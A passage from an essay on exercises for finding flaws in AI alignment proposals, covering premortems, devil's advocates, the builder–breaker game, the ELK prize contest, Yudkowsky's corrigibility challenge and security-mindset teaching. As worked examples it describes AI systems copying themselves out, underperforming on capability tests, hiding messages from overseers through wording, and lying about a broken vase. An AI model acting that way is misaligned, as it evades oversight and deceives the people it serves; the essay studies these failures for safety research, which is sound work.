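But a story can also fail because of an assumption that nobody wrote down. All four of Coral's claims could be true and an attacker could still steal the file of hashed passwords and test guesses on their own computer. At ten billion guesses a second, they would try all the 50-bit possibilities in about 31 hours. Coral's list leaves out the assumption that every guess goes through the login page. The second step includes a check for missing assumptions but no method for noticing them, so the exercise is better at testing assumptions than at finding them.

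### A safety story for an AI system

Yudkowsky includes the exercise because he is trying to do something similar for AI. He wants to replace the belief that his AI won't want to kill anyone. His first attempt claims that training with a particular loss function leads only to networks with certain properties, and that no network with those properties would work out how to kill its programmers.

He admits that this version still contains too much language about goals, but splitting the belief in two lets a critic attack each claim separately. The critic can attack the first claim by describing a network without those properties that training might also produce, as the ELK breaker does with the human simulator. The critic can attack the second by looking for a dangerous network that does have the properties.

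The exercise is easier to follow with a smaller proposal. Yudkowsky suggested suspending an AI system once it has improved by a set amount. Suppose a laboratory does this by testing its AI on the same tasks after every hour of training. If the score is more than five points higher than when a person last reviewed the system, the computer pauses training until someone reviews the system again. The laboratory's safety story is that training will pause before the AI becomes dangerous. "Dangerous" is too vague to check, so suppose the laboratory mainly worries that the AI will copy itself to an outside computer.

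| First draft | Factual version | Is it believable? |
|---|---|---|
| The tests will reveal dangerous progress | Any AI that can copy itself out scores more than five points above the last reviewed version | Doubtful, because the tests may not cover the skills it needs |
| The tests are frequent enough | The AI can't go from being unable to copy itself out to doing so within an hour | Perhaps, but this is a guess about speed |
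| The pause is effective | No computer runs the AI during a pause | Not if staff are already using a copy for other work |
| The reviewer will catch any problem | The reviewer tries to get the AI to copy itself out before restarting training | Yes, if the laboratory requires and records this |

The first assumption fails most easily. Suppose the last version to be reviewed scored 60 and couldn't copy itself out. After more training, the AI scores 63 and can copy itself out, because it has learnt a lot about computer networks and the test has few questions on them. The AI hasn't hidden anything, but training continues. The laboratory could add a direct test of whether the AI can copy itself out. The story would then depend on the AI trying its best in that test, which is also hard to believe when it has something to gain by failing.

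The second row is a problem for a different reason. Yudkowsky wanted a design that stays safe however fast the AI improves, and the hourly schedule brings back the assumption about speed. This is easy to miss when the tests in the story are described only as "frequent enough".

Yudkowsky reports no trial of the exercise. When Amber asks whether it trains the deeper skill, Coral replies that she is "wildly guessing it might". Yudkowsky hopes it will help people who already have good ordinary paranoia and some innate talent.

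### Imagining that the plan has already failed

Researchers have tested the premortem more thoroughly. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for teams about to start a project. The leader explains the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. In *The Pre-Mortem*, the US National Weather Service's version of Klein's instructions, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so embarrassing that the team members are no longer speaking to one another.

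Each person then writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until they have shared them all. The manager uses the list to improve the plan. The exercise takes about an hour.

In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people produced about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they considered that it might. They didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the study doesn't show that people identified more of them correctly. But in his 2007 article for Harvard Business Review, *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein wrote that the study found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying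 reasons for future outcomes. His claim is often repeated in discussions of the premortem. Collins compares it with the study in *The premortem*.

Someone who thinks of 13 possible failures in an alignment proposal instead of 10 is no closer to rejecting a bad plan if the extra three are trivial and neither list includes the decisive flaw.

Later studies tested the premortem itself, and Collins describes two of them. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu and assigned them to one of five conditions. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. But losing confidence is useful only if the plan is worse than people thought. The students could also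 have become much less confident without noticing the plan's worst problem, then regained confidence because of solutions that wouldn't work.

A 2016 study by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff comes closer to measuring whether people find the flaw that matters. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams spent 45 minutes looking for risks in the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Experts rated the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used.

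The premortem teams found more risks that scored highly on both measures and made better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some potentially catastrophic problems, and the premortem teams found more of these too. This is the best evidence here that the exercise can reveal serious flaws that planners missed. But with only about 20 teams, a few unusually good ones could have strongly affected the results, and brainstorming is a fairly easy alternative to beat.

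*Premortem light* tested whether a shorter version of the exercise improved teams' performance. Working in small teams, 48 student officer cadets at Michigan Tech tackled six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used the short premortem for half of them and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. They must have noticed something useful, but we can't tell from the study whether it was one decisive flaw or several small ones. The cadets also learnt within minutes whether a plan worked, so they could improve at judging plans in a way that alignment researchers often can't.

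### Blaming the weather

Most of these premortems involved teams. A researcher checking their own proposal is more like the 2,345 participants in four studies from *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

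The premortem again made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, rather than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. Blaming luck is often reasonable in basketball predictions, but the pattern appeared in other tasks too.

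An alignment researcher could do the same thing without noticing. If asked to imagine that a proposal has failed, they might write that a rival laboratory rushed, that managers ignored the instructions or that the money ran out. These could all happen, but none is a flaw in the training method. An obvious remedy is to combine the two exercises by asking which line of the safety story turned out to be false. I know of no test of this combination, so it's only a reasonable guess that it would help.

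It's also unclear how much a team adds. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, showed students an email giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. In the first experiment, with 53 students, only the premortem group lost more confidence in this plan than a control group did. In the second, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and the researchers found no difference in confidence. With so few students, they could easily have missed one. They also hadn't yet analysed the reasons and solutions the students gave, so we don't know whether students found better objections alone or in groups.

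### Hidden flaws and unspoken ones

Klein's own examples suggest another explanation of how premortems help, which is that they get people to say what they already know. In one that Collins recounts, a team was building software to help the military plan air campaigns. During the premortem, someone who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

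One person already knew about the problem and others knew a solution. The premortem gave them a reason to speak, and it didn't need to make anyone better at finding flaws. Klein argues in Harvard Business Review that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice their doubts during planning.

The same question came up about Yudkowsky's missing list. A premortem takes only an hour and could help a lot if alignment researchers mostly keep quiet about flaws they have seen. If nobody in the room has seen the flaw, a premortem can help only by getting people to think of something new. Gallop and colleagues' torpedo study suggests that premortems sometimes do this, since its participants hadn't worked on the original project. Researchers could test this more directly by asking each person to write down their private doubts before the premortem. Any serious flaw that comes up only during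 the premortem would probably be new.

### Considering the opposite

Another technique is to imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tend to be more convinced by the study that supports their own view.

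Telling the students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to prevent this. It worked much better to have them ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be unbiased didn't include a method, and the students probably thought they were already being fair.

Suppose a detector flags 19 of 20 models that a laboratory has deliberately trained to deceive people, and its inventor takes this as good evidence that it works. The inventor could ask whether they would have accepted the same test as a refutation if the detector had flagged only one. If they would have objected that models trained to deceive are too unlike real deceptive models, they should have the same worry about the good result.

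This exercise helps people judge evidence they already have. Lord, Lepper and Preston measured how the students rated the studies and how their opinions changed, but didn't ask them to find a flaw that nobody had mentioned. The exercise is therefore closer to what the detector example at the start called recognition than to problem-finding.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people produce the opposing reasons themselves. For each two-choice question, participants listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing one and estimating the probability that they were right. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In a second experiment, people chose an answer first and then gave a reason. Their confidence matched their accuracy better if they gave a reason against their choice, but not if they gave only a reason for it. This fits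 what Trouche and colleagues later found about people defending their own answers.

The results may depend on the task. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students who listed reasons why they might do badly on a coming exam became less overconfident about it and better at predicting when they would finish preparing. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, tried to replicate this and couldn't. They recommended caution until others had tried, which seems right for a single failed replication presented as a conference poster.

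All of these experiments on listing reasons measured confidence. Better-judged confidence helps someone decide whether to use a proposal, because a researcher who is 60 per cent sure should demand more checks than one who is 99 per cent sure, but it doesn't identify what to fix.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Researchers can also ask someone else to argue against their proposals. Trouche and colleagues explain their results with a theory that human reasoning works best in conversation. In this theory, people can start with a weak argument because listeners will object to the bad parts, and they save their effort for checking what others tell them. If the theory is right, researchers may gain more from finding a good critic than from trying to become good critics themselves.

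The usual way to guarantee criticism is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever they really think. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate they tested. Related work by Nemeth suggested that a devil's advocate may even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already hold.

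One likely reason is that people easily dismiss an objection when they know the speaker had to make one. They may also feel that they have considered the other side just because someone was assigned to present it. But Nemeth's result concerns the quality of a group's solutions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a sincere dissenter is more likely to find the decisive flaw in a plan.

The breaker in the ELK game is also a devil's advocate, but under the worst-case standard, the builder can't dismiss a counterexample just because the breaker doubts it will happen. Ordinary review meetings have no such rule. A laboratory that wants honest criticism in these meetings would probably do better to invite a colleague who already doubts the proposal than to assign the role of devil's advocate to whoever is free.

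Critics need skill as well as sincerity. In the dialogue for MIRI, Coral says that competent ordinary paranoids take a promising idea to the most skilled people they can find and ask them to look for flaws in it, because those people may see it from a different angle or know standard attacks. A sincere critic who doesn't know how the system works may raise only false alarms like those lc describes, and the author may then dismiss the next critic too quickly.

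## What exercises have alignment researchers tried, and what do the results show?

Alignment researchers have published several exercises for becoming a better critic. Most are versions of the builder–breaker game, and the people who recommend them rely on their own experience. Yudkowsky's public challenge and the ELK prize contest are better documented, because some of the answers are public.

### Playing the game on the whole problem

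ELK is only one part of alignment. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski suggests playing the game on the whole problem, at least for a while:

1. Take avoiding an AI catastrophe as the goal, or use whatever statement of the alignment problem seems right to you.
2. Propose a plan, look for a counterexample, then repair or replace the plan.
3. Once you have a vague but plausible plan in plain English, list the terms you would have to define better before you could judge it or fill in the details.
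4. Try to give those terms technical definitions, and note any other unclear concepts you run into.

Demski's reason is that alignment has many established sub-problems, such as stopping AI systems from gaming their rewards, but no specific plan for combining their solutions. Someone who picks a sub-problem can't be very confident that solving it will help. A commenter agreed and doubted that anyone had split alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately.

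The exercise produces a list of research problems as well as failure modes. Demski says that when people do the exercise on the whole alignment problem, words like "agent", "optimisation" and "values" keep coming up, and confusion about them seems to block progress. He advises readers to try the exercise before looking at his examples of high-level plans, so that the examples don't influence them.

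### A version with stopping rules

Langosco (2023), in *An Exercise to Build Intuitions on AGI Risk*, gives fuller instructions for what turned out to be basically the same exercise. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Nobody can yet test a plan for controlling AGI on an actual AGI, and Langosco knows of no way other than this exercise to train people's judgement about which plans are promising.

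1. Write down a plausible story of how people might avoid extinction or loss of control. A paragraph is enough, and the plan can involve laws or agreements between companies.
2. Take the part that seems weakest and describe it in detail, for example by specifying the training method or what a government does. If you have to twist the details to make the plan work, you have probably found a flaw.
3. Look for one or two flaws that break the plan as written. Don't list ones you consider far-fetched.
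4. Show the plan to other people, because anyone can design something that they can't break themselves.
5. Stop looking for flaws when you are much more pessimistic about this exact plan than you were at the start.
6. Repair the plan and repeat. Start again with a new idea if you can't repair it, or if it now needs a long list of things to go right.

In Langosco's example, the builder proposes an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions. It would be valuable, and the builder argues that it would have no reason to act against people because it has no agency. The breaker objects that even if the oracle is safe, it doesn't prevent a rival laboratory from building an AI that acts in the world six months later and causes a catastrophe. The builder then proposes training the oracle to predict whether a research programme will end badly and what someone could say to persuade the people running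 it to stop.

Langosco's example ends there, but a breaker could reply that an AI that predicts which words will change someone's mind has learnt a lot about how to manipulate people, including its owners. A player following Demski's instructions would also add "agency" to the list of terms to define, because the argument that the plan is safe depends on the oracle having no agency.

The advice to ignore far-fetched flaws is the opposite of the worst-case standard in the ELK game. It keeps players from spending time on implausible problems, but it could also make them miss the danger Shlegeris described, in which a hundred individually unlikely failures together make failure probable. The instructions are also inconsistent about how good a plan has to be before anyone attacks it. Langosco first tells pessimists that a 5 to 10 per cent chance of success is great, and later tells players to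 write down plans they think have a better than even chance.

The second rule is there because, Langosco warns, players who never believed in the plan won't be surprised when it fails and so won't learn from the flaw. The same goes for players who list objections they don't believe. The rule should help with the problem Nemeth found with devil's advocates.

Langosco tells players that they are doing the exercise right if they change their minds or fill in missing details. Either is a reasonable sign that they are engaged, but people can change their minds for bad reasons, as the students who did a premortem on the flu plan may have done.

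### More practice, and on complete plans

Langosco ran an earlier version as a workshop and mentions that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, runs a similar exercise. Job advertisements for MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, linked to Demski's post in 2023 and 2024, as did two comments on an open letter to the organisers in April 2023. These links are evidence that people associated with the programme thought the exercise relevant, but not that participants got better at finding flaws.

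In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (22 November 2025), tsvibt advised beginners to play the builder–breaker game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. tsvibt suggested that they break five proposals, do something else, then come up with one or two of their own and break those along with some from the literature.

Like Demski, tsvibt wants beginners to work on complete plans, because otherwise they won't learn about shell games. A shell game here presumably means moving the hard part of the problem into whichever component nobody is examining. For example, a plan to have one AI supervise another looks good if nobody asks how to align the supervisor, and a person who works only on the supervised AI may never ask.

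tsvibt adds a step for when a proposal fails, which is to turn the failure into a general claim of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X". The player then tries to refute the claim by thinking of a proposal that works without X. This reverses the usual roles, since the counterexample is now a plan that succeeds. It could help with Turner's worry that people treat a breaker's objection as conclusive, because they have to attack the lesson they drew from it as well.

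tsvibt also tells people to read fairly little of the alignment literature, because the field has failed to state its own problems well. Langosco provides a reading list that includes *AGI Ruin* and criticisms of other plans. If the goal is to find flaws unprompted, there's something to be said for trying before reading, as Demski suggests. But a beginner who reads nothing may spend months rediscovering standard objections, and is more likely to produce the kind of almost-working attack that lc complained about.

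This advice comes from tsvibt, who spent about ten years on the problem and describes their success in mentoring others as unknown. tsvibt openly offers the advice without evidence or justification, so the figure of five or ten times reflects how strongly one experienced person believes in the exercise.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

After Hubinger and others replied that many people could have written something like *AGI Ruin*, someone asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged them to do it. He answered later in June 2022 with *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. He didn't expect the test to persuade anyone and said he didn't really believe in such tests, because he could easily fail one that someone else had built around something they found easy.

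Yudkowsky set readers an exercise on corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down if they made a mistake in building it. He was writing a passage of about 2,000 words for an online novel, listing principles for an AI that does one limited task without destroying the world. The principles included having a low impact on everything else and being easy to shut down. He gave readers a day or so to write a better list before he published his.

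Each principle is meant to prevent some failure, so writing the list is practice in thinking of failures and how to prevent them. Anyone can still try it by writing for an hour or two and then comparing their list with the other answers and with Yudkowsky's text, which *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces. They could make the practice more useful by noting, next to each principle, the failure it is meant to prevent and a case in which it wouldn't prevent it.

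One reader listed 15 principles in about 40 minutes. The third was that the AI should ultimately want to stop existing, and that completing its task should be the simplest way to do so. A commenter objected that a powerful AI might instead blow itself up, or destroy enough of the world that nobody could rebuild the AI. The principle removes one reason for an AI to resist being shut down, but gives it a new reason to cause this kind of destruction.

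Another suggestion was to have the AI evaluate every plan twice, the second time with random noise added to its predictions of what people will do. If the plan fails the second time, it probably relied on manipulating someone, so the AI should discard it. A breaker could point out that many harmless plans also rely on people behaving as expected, such as a plan to send a parcel, which fails if the courier acts at random.

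A third answer took perhaps two or three hours to write, and the writer noticed a flaw in it unprompted. Two of its principles are that the AI should avoid affecting anything outside a small region of space and time, and that it should avoid thinking about anything outside that region. But an AI can't avoid side effects elsewhere without thinking about them. The writer proposed choosing tasks where the principles don't conflict, and having the system stop with a clear error message if they do.

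Christiano replied that the challenge had usefully prompted him to think about corrigibility, but that the exercise itself didn't seem very useful and the verdict would come down to taste. He thought a long list of properties was the wrong kind of answer, and gave an example instead. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It could admit what happened, clean up the pieces without mentioning them, make a weak attempt to hide the accident, or buy an identical vase and lie about it. The owner would rate the first three in that order, from best to worst, but would rate the last option highest because they would never find out about the replacement.

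Two very different kinds of behaviour therefore get high ratings, while the behaviour in between gets low ones. Christiano thought that anyone trying to build a corrigible AI should work on understanding this gap, and that ELK was usually a better way to do so because it makes clearer what people want from the AI.

The challenge showed that several people could quickly produce principles and objections on request. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled*, a later post, expands one of the answers, which its writer found useful enough to spend about three hours on. But Yudkowsky hadn't appointed a judge or said what would make one list better than another. He had also told people what to write about and given examples, and the answers drew on years of earlier work. The results therefore can't settle the original dispute over whether anyone else could have written *AGI Ruin* without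 being asked.

### The ELK contest

The ELK contest had clearer rules. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited anyone to submit a training strategy for ELK. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy would win $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples the Center had already described, so the breaker would need a new one to defeat it. The Center offered $50,000 for a strategy it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break.

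The Alignment Research Center reported receiving 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The main prizes therefore averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

The Center said that several entries contained ideas, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but didn't say how many. Most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more alike than it had expected. The Center didn't count how many entries failed against known counterexamples. The 32 prizes are only a rough guide to how many didn't fail, because people could enter several proposals and generally received one prize for their best.

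The Center published the main types of proposal, which covered about 90 per cent of the entries, and the problems with them. These examples show what the game was like for entrants.

One group of entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a theft behind a rigged camera changes the direct translator's answers but not the human simulator's. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that uses this internal state as a source of random numbers to select a story that fits the footage. Its answers vary a lot but have nothing to do with what happened. The best of these proposals received honourable mentions.

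Random answers aren't much use, so other entrants proposed giving the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarding the reporter if they help that AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But the reporter could send the second AI hidden messages through its choice of wording, for example by choosing between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond remains safe", which mean the same to a person. The Center thought the reporter could nearly always do this, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals with this flaw.

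Some entrants had anticipated that the reporter might use codes, so they restricted it to short answers and checked that the answers were consistent. The breaker then needed facts that the reporter could invent without contradicting anything, such as events on the dark side of the moon. Designers could exclude questions about the moon, but many details of the room are just as unconstrained whenever someone might have tampered with the camera. The Center awarded these proposals prizes because it thought this counterexample required a substantial extra assumption about how badly things could go.

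Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalise reporters in training if their answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. For example, a robber might hide a theft by raising a screen in front of the camera and showing a film of the diamond on it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth it goes up entirely between two frames. Very little has changed since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator still reports a theft. The human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe", so it would be penalised.

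The Center's counterexample is a predictor that stores information as sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them barely changes the predictor but could greatly change the world it describes. The direct translator then has to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty may favour the human simulator.

Another prize-winning idea was to train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and keep the changes from one reporter to the next as simple as possible. If the reporter for the first, simple predictor was honest, later ones might stay honest. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will remain so. But a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting the world. The reporter would then need a completely new way to translate what the predictor knows, and simulating a person might be a simpler addition.

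Entrants had to anticipate objections, but the Center had given them a list of known objections and did most of the breaking itself. The contest therefore tested people's ability to build around flaws they had been told about more than their ability to find flaws themselves. However, the rules also allowed people to submit a broad approach together with a new counterexample that defeated it.

### Did entrants learn the method?

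The contest was partly meant to teach. The Alignment Research Center encouraged people to ask basic questions and told those who sent in a rough outline whether it might qualify. One participant, who was new to AI safety, later wrote in a review posted under the Center's announcement of the ELK report that most of the value had come from seeing the builder–breaker method in action. The reviewer credited the report's many worked examples. These weren't part of the contest, which mainly gave people a reason to study them.

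The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500. People held weekend retreats about it, and those in Berkeley discussed their strategies over lunch and dinner. ELK gave many junior researchers their first chance to find out whether theoretical work suited them. But the reviewer had some sympathy for the argument that so much attention to one problem had reduced independent thinking, and remained unconvinced by the Center's reasons for assuming the worst case. Many people were also unsure whether solving ELK would solve all of alignment. Demski's and tsvibt's advice to start with complete plans addresses this confusion.

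Another reviewer gave up after a few pages. We probably hear less from readers who gave up, because those who got the most out of the report had the most reason to write about it.

The list of winners is no better as evidence that the contest trained anyone. The post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains that the contest existed mostly to find people the Center might hire. Its writer expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Those who persisted were probably unusually patient and technically able to begin with. Some winners had years of relevant experience, including Demski and Carl Shulman, whom the Center had thanked for comments on the ELK report.

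The graders also knew who had written each proposal. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people and lists awards totalling $70,000 to eight of those people. The Center said it would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he hadn't been on its board. Disclosing this was honest, but it is hard to judge a board member's idea exactly as one would a stranger's. The Center admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls and to using slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

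A later contest by AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for work on corrigibility and on AI systems that learn the wrong goal. It drew 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes. Thane Ruthenis, who had already won a prize in the ELK contest, won one of them, worth $11,000. Practice on ELK may have helped, but someone already good at this kind of work would also be likely to win twice. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how similar people did without the practice.

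### A test that would measure training

Researchers could test whether ten hours of the builder–breaker game make people better at finding flaws by randomly assigning volunteers either to play it or to spend the same amount of time reading and discussing alignment proposals. Random assignment should make the two groups about equal in talent and enthusiasm. The second group should also learn about AI during those hours, because otherwise the players might do better only because they had more time to learn about it.

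Afterwards, everyone would get the same new proposals, each with a serious flaw that the researchers already know about but haven't published. Some ELK entries could be suitable, since the Center knows what is wrong with them and didn't post them all. The researchers should also include proposals from other areas of alignment, so that people who have only memorised the human simulator don't get full marks.

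Graders would not know who wrote each answer or which group the writer was in. They would check for the known flaw, using a description agreed on beforehand, and judge separately whether any other objections were sound. They should also count false alarms, because otherwise someone could score well by objecting to everything. Including a few proposals that experts had tried and failed to break would make this habit easier to spot.

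Participants would repeat the test with different proposals after, say, three months, to check whether the effect lasts. The researchers could then also test whether participants find problems unprompted, by asking only how much computing power a flawed plan would need and seeing who mentions the flaw.

If 40 per cent of the reading group found the main flaw in a proposal and the game raised this to 60 per cent, a study like this would need about 97 people per group, each reviewing one proposal, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That's 194 people in total, about the number of proposals in the ELK contest. Giving each person several proposals would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who does well on one proposal will tend to do well on the others. A workshop with 20 participants could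 be a useful trial run, but would probably miss even an effect this large.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The graders can only check for flaws that somebody knows about. Software engineers face the same problem when they inspect a program, and they have borrowed a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

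Suppose two critics independently examine an alignment proposal. The first finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second critic has found six of the first critic's 12 flaws, or half. If the second critic is equally good at finding the rest, the ten flaws on their list are half of all the flaws, so there should be about 20. In general, the estimate is

N = (a × b) / s

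where a and b are the numbers of flaws each critic found and s is the number they share. Here this gives (12 × 10) / 6 = 20. Together the critics have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, the estimate is rough. With lists this short, its standard error is about three, so the true total could plausibly be from 16 to 25.

The first assumption is that the critics work independently. If they talk to each other or learnt from the same list of counterexamples, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the work, so that one checks the mathematics and the other the training data, their findings will overlap too little, and the estimate will be too high. If they find no flaws in common, the formula divides by zero.

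The method also assumes that flaws are about equally easy to find, which is probably its worst problem when applied to alignment proposals. Suppose a proposal has 40 flaws, ten of them obvious and 30 subtle. Each of two critics has a 90 per cent chance of finding any obvious flaw and a 10 per cent chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each finds nine obvious flaws and three subtle ones, and they have 8.4 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 17. The critics would conclude that they had missed one or two flaws when they had missed about 24, nearly all of them subtle.

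A third assumption is that someone can tell when two critics have found the same flaw. Hubinger and his reader couldn't agree on this even with both texts in front of them. In the example with 12 and 10 flaws, if a judge decides that one of the six matches is really two different flaws, the estimated total rises to 24 and the estimated number still undiscovered rises from four to seven. If the judge instead accepts a seventh match, the number still undiscovered falls to about two.

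False alarms also distort the estimate. Suppose three of the unshared objections on each list are mistaken. The critics have then found nine and seven real flaws, still with six in common, and the estimated total falls from 20 to between 10 and 11.

Two critics have good reason to keep looking if they found few of the same flaws, but it's much riskier for them to stop because they found many of the same ones. The ELK entrants had similar ideas partly because they had all read the same report, so the similarity of their proposals is poor evidence that few other ideas remain.

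## Can adversarial thinking be taught to computing students?

Security teachers have been trying to train people to find flaws for longer than alignment researchers have, and they can try their exercises on whole classes. They usually call the skill adversarial thinking. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity* (Hamman and Hopkinson, 2016) quotes a 2013 editorial by the computer scientist Fred Schneider (not Bruce Schneier), who asked whether the skill can be taught or only some people can develop it. He wrote that nobody knew, and that security education researchers weren't trying hard to find out.

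### Practising on products, exams and daily life

Tadayoshi Kohno, who taught the University of Washington course that Schneier praised, had his students write security reviews of everyday products. They described the product and what was worth protecting, then worked out who might attack it, where it was weak and how to defend it. At the car dealership that handed over a car to someone who gave only a last name, the cars are worth protecting, and anyone who overhears a customer's name could be an attacker. The weakness is that staff treat knowing the name as proof of ownership, and an obvious defence is to ask for identification.

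The fixed headings make reviews easy to repeat and mark, but a student who has to write something under "weaknesses" already knows that there should be some, so the exercise gives practice in finding flaws on request.

Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* gives students less guidance. The instructor has them read Schneier's examples, pay attention to the world in the same way, and post what they notice in a shared Slack channel. A sentence or two is usually enough, and the instructor welcomes unspectacular ideas. Students get three points for a post before the midterm break and three for another before the end of classes.

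These students choose what to examine and when, so a post might come from something they noticed while buying a train ticket. That is closer to finding flaws unprompted. However, two posts in a term earn full marks, and a student could write both by looking for flaws an hour before the deadline. Posts beyond the required two would be better evidence of a habit, especially if students kept posting after the course ended.

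In a 2011 article on why teachers should teach students to cheat, Gregory Conti and James Caroland described an exercise in which their students had to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory at short notice. The instructors expected them to cheat and not get caught. One student memorised the first ten digits and made up the rest, correctly betting that nobody would check them all.

His trick worked because he found a false assumption in the exam, that whoever marks an answer reads it. The exam gives students quick and clear feedback on whether their idea worked, which people who criticise alignment proposals rarely get. But the students know from the start that they should look for a way round the rules, and that the instructors think there is one.

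### What does the skill consist of?

Teachers often define adversarial thinking as thinking like a hacker, which leaves unclear what to teach. Hamman and Hopkinson divide it into three abilities, using the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory that intelligence has analytical, creative and practical parts. They define adversarial thinking as the ability to adopt hackers' technical skills, unconventional perspective and strategic reasoning.

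They illustrate all three with an intruder whom Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s. The intruder knew the Unix operating system about as well as a professional administrator, and he planned ahead by leaving himself hidden ways back in. His unconventional move was to exploit a text editor's mail feature, which delivered mail by moving a file into the recipient's directory. He realised that it would also move a file into the system's own directory, where the computer would run it and give him an administrator's powers. The developers had probably never considered this, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send mail there.

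Of the three abilities, this one is the closest to problem-finding, and Hamman and Hopkinson are least sure that teachers can improve it. They say nobody yet knows whether exercises such as the cheating exam develop students' creativity or merely reveal it. They expect teaching it to be difficult because they think most technical people are "left-brained" and prefer rules to unconventional ideas. This is a popular stereotype and weak support for their pessimism. But they are right to question what the exercises do, because a teacher who sets the pi exam and gets 30 clever answers can't tell from them whether the students were just as clever the week before.

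Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, object to defining adversarial thinking by reference to hackers, because such definitions can become circular if a hacker is just someone who thinks adversarially, and because they imply that hackers are a fixed type of person. They start instead from a definition in a 2017 curriculum, which concerns what an opponent might do to prevent a desired result. They broaden it to include any result very different from what a system's builders intended, even if nobody means harm. The broader definition suits alignment better because many of the failures in earlier sections have no human attacker.

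### Students with little or no security training

Teachers need to know what students could do before a course to tell whether it worked. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee asked 15 computer science undergraduates to think aloud while working on a programming task for up to an hour (*Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, 2025). Two had taken a cryptography class, and the others had no formal security training.

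The students worked on a text adventure game that gives players a passcode when they stop, so they can continue later. In the version the students received, the passcode was the name of the current level, so a player could skip ahead by typing the name of a later one. The students had to write a better passcode system. The instructions said that players would try to cheat, and the researchers warned that other participants might try to break the code.

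Thirteen of the 15 students showed some awareness of threats, and eight tried an attack. The most common attack used the game's healing feature, which accepted any number and so let players exceed their maximum health. One student noticed almost immediately that each level offers only two health upgrades, so a passcode that gives a player on the third level six or eight of them is suspicious.

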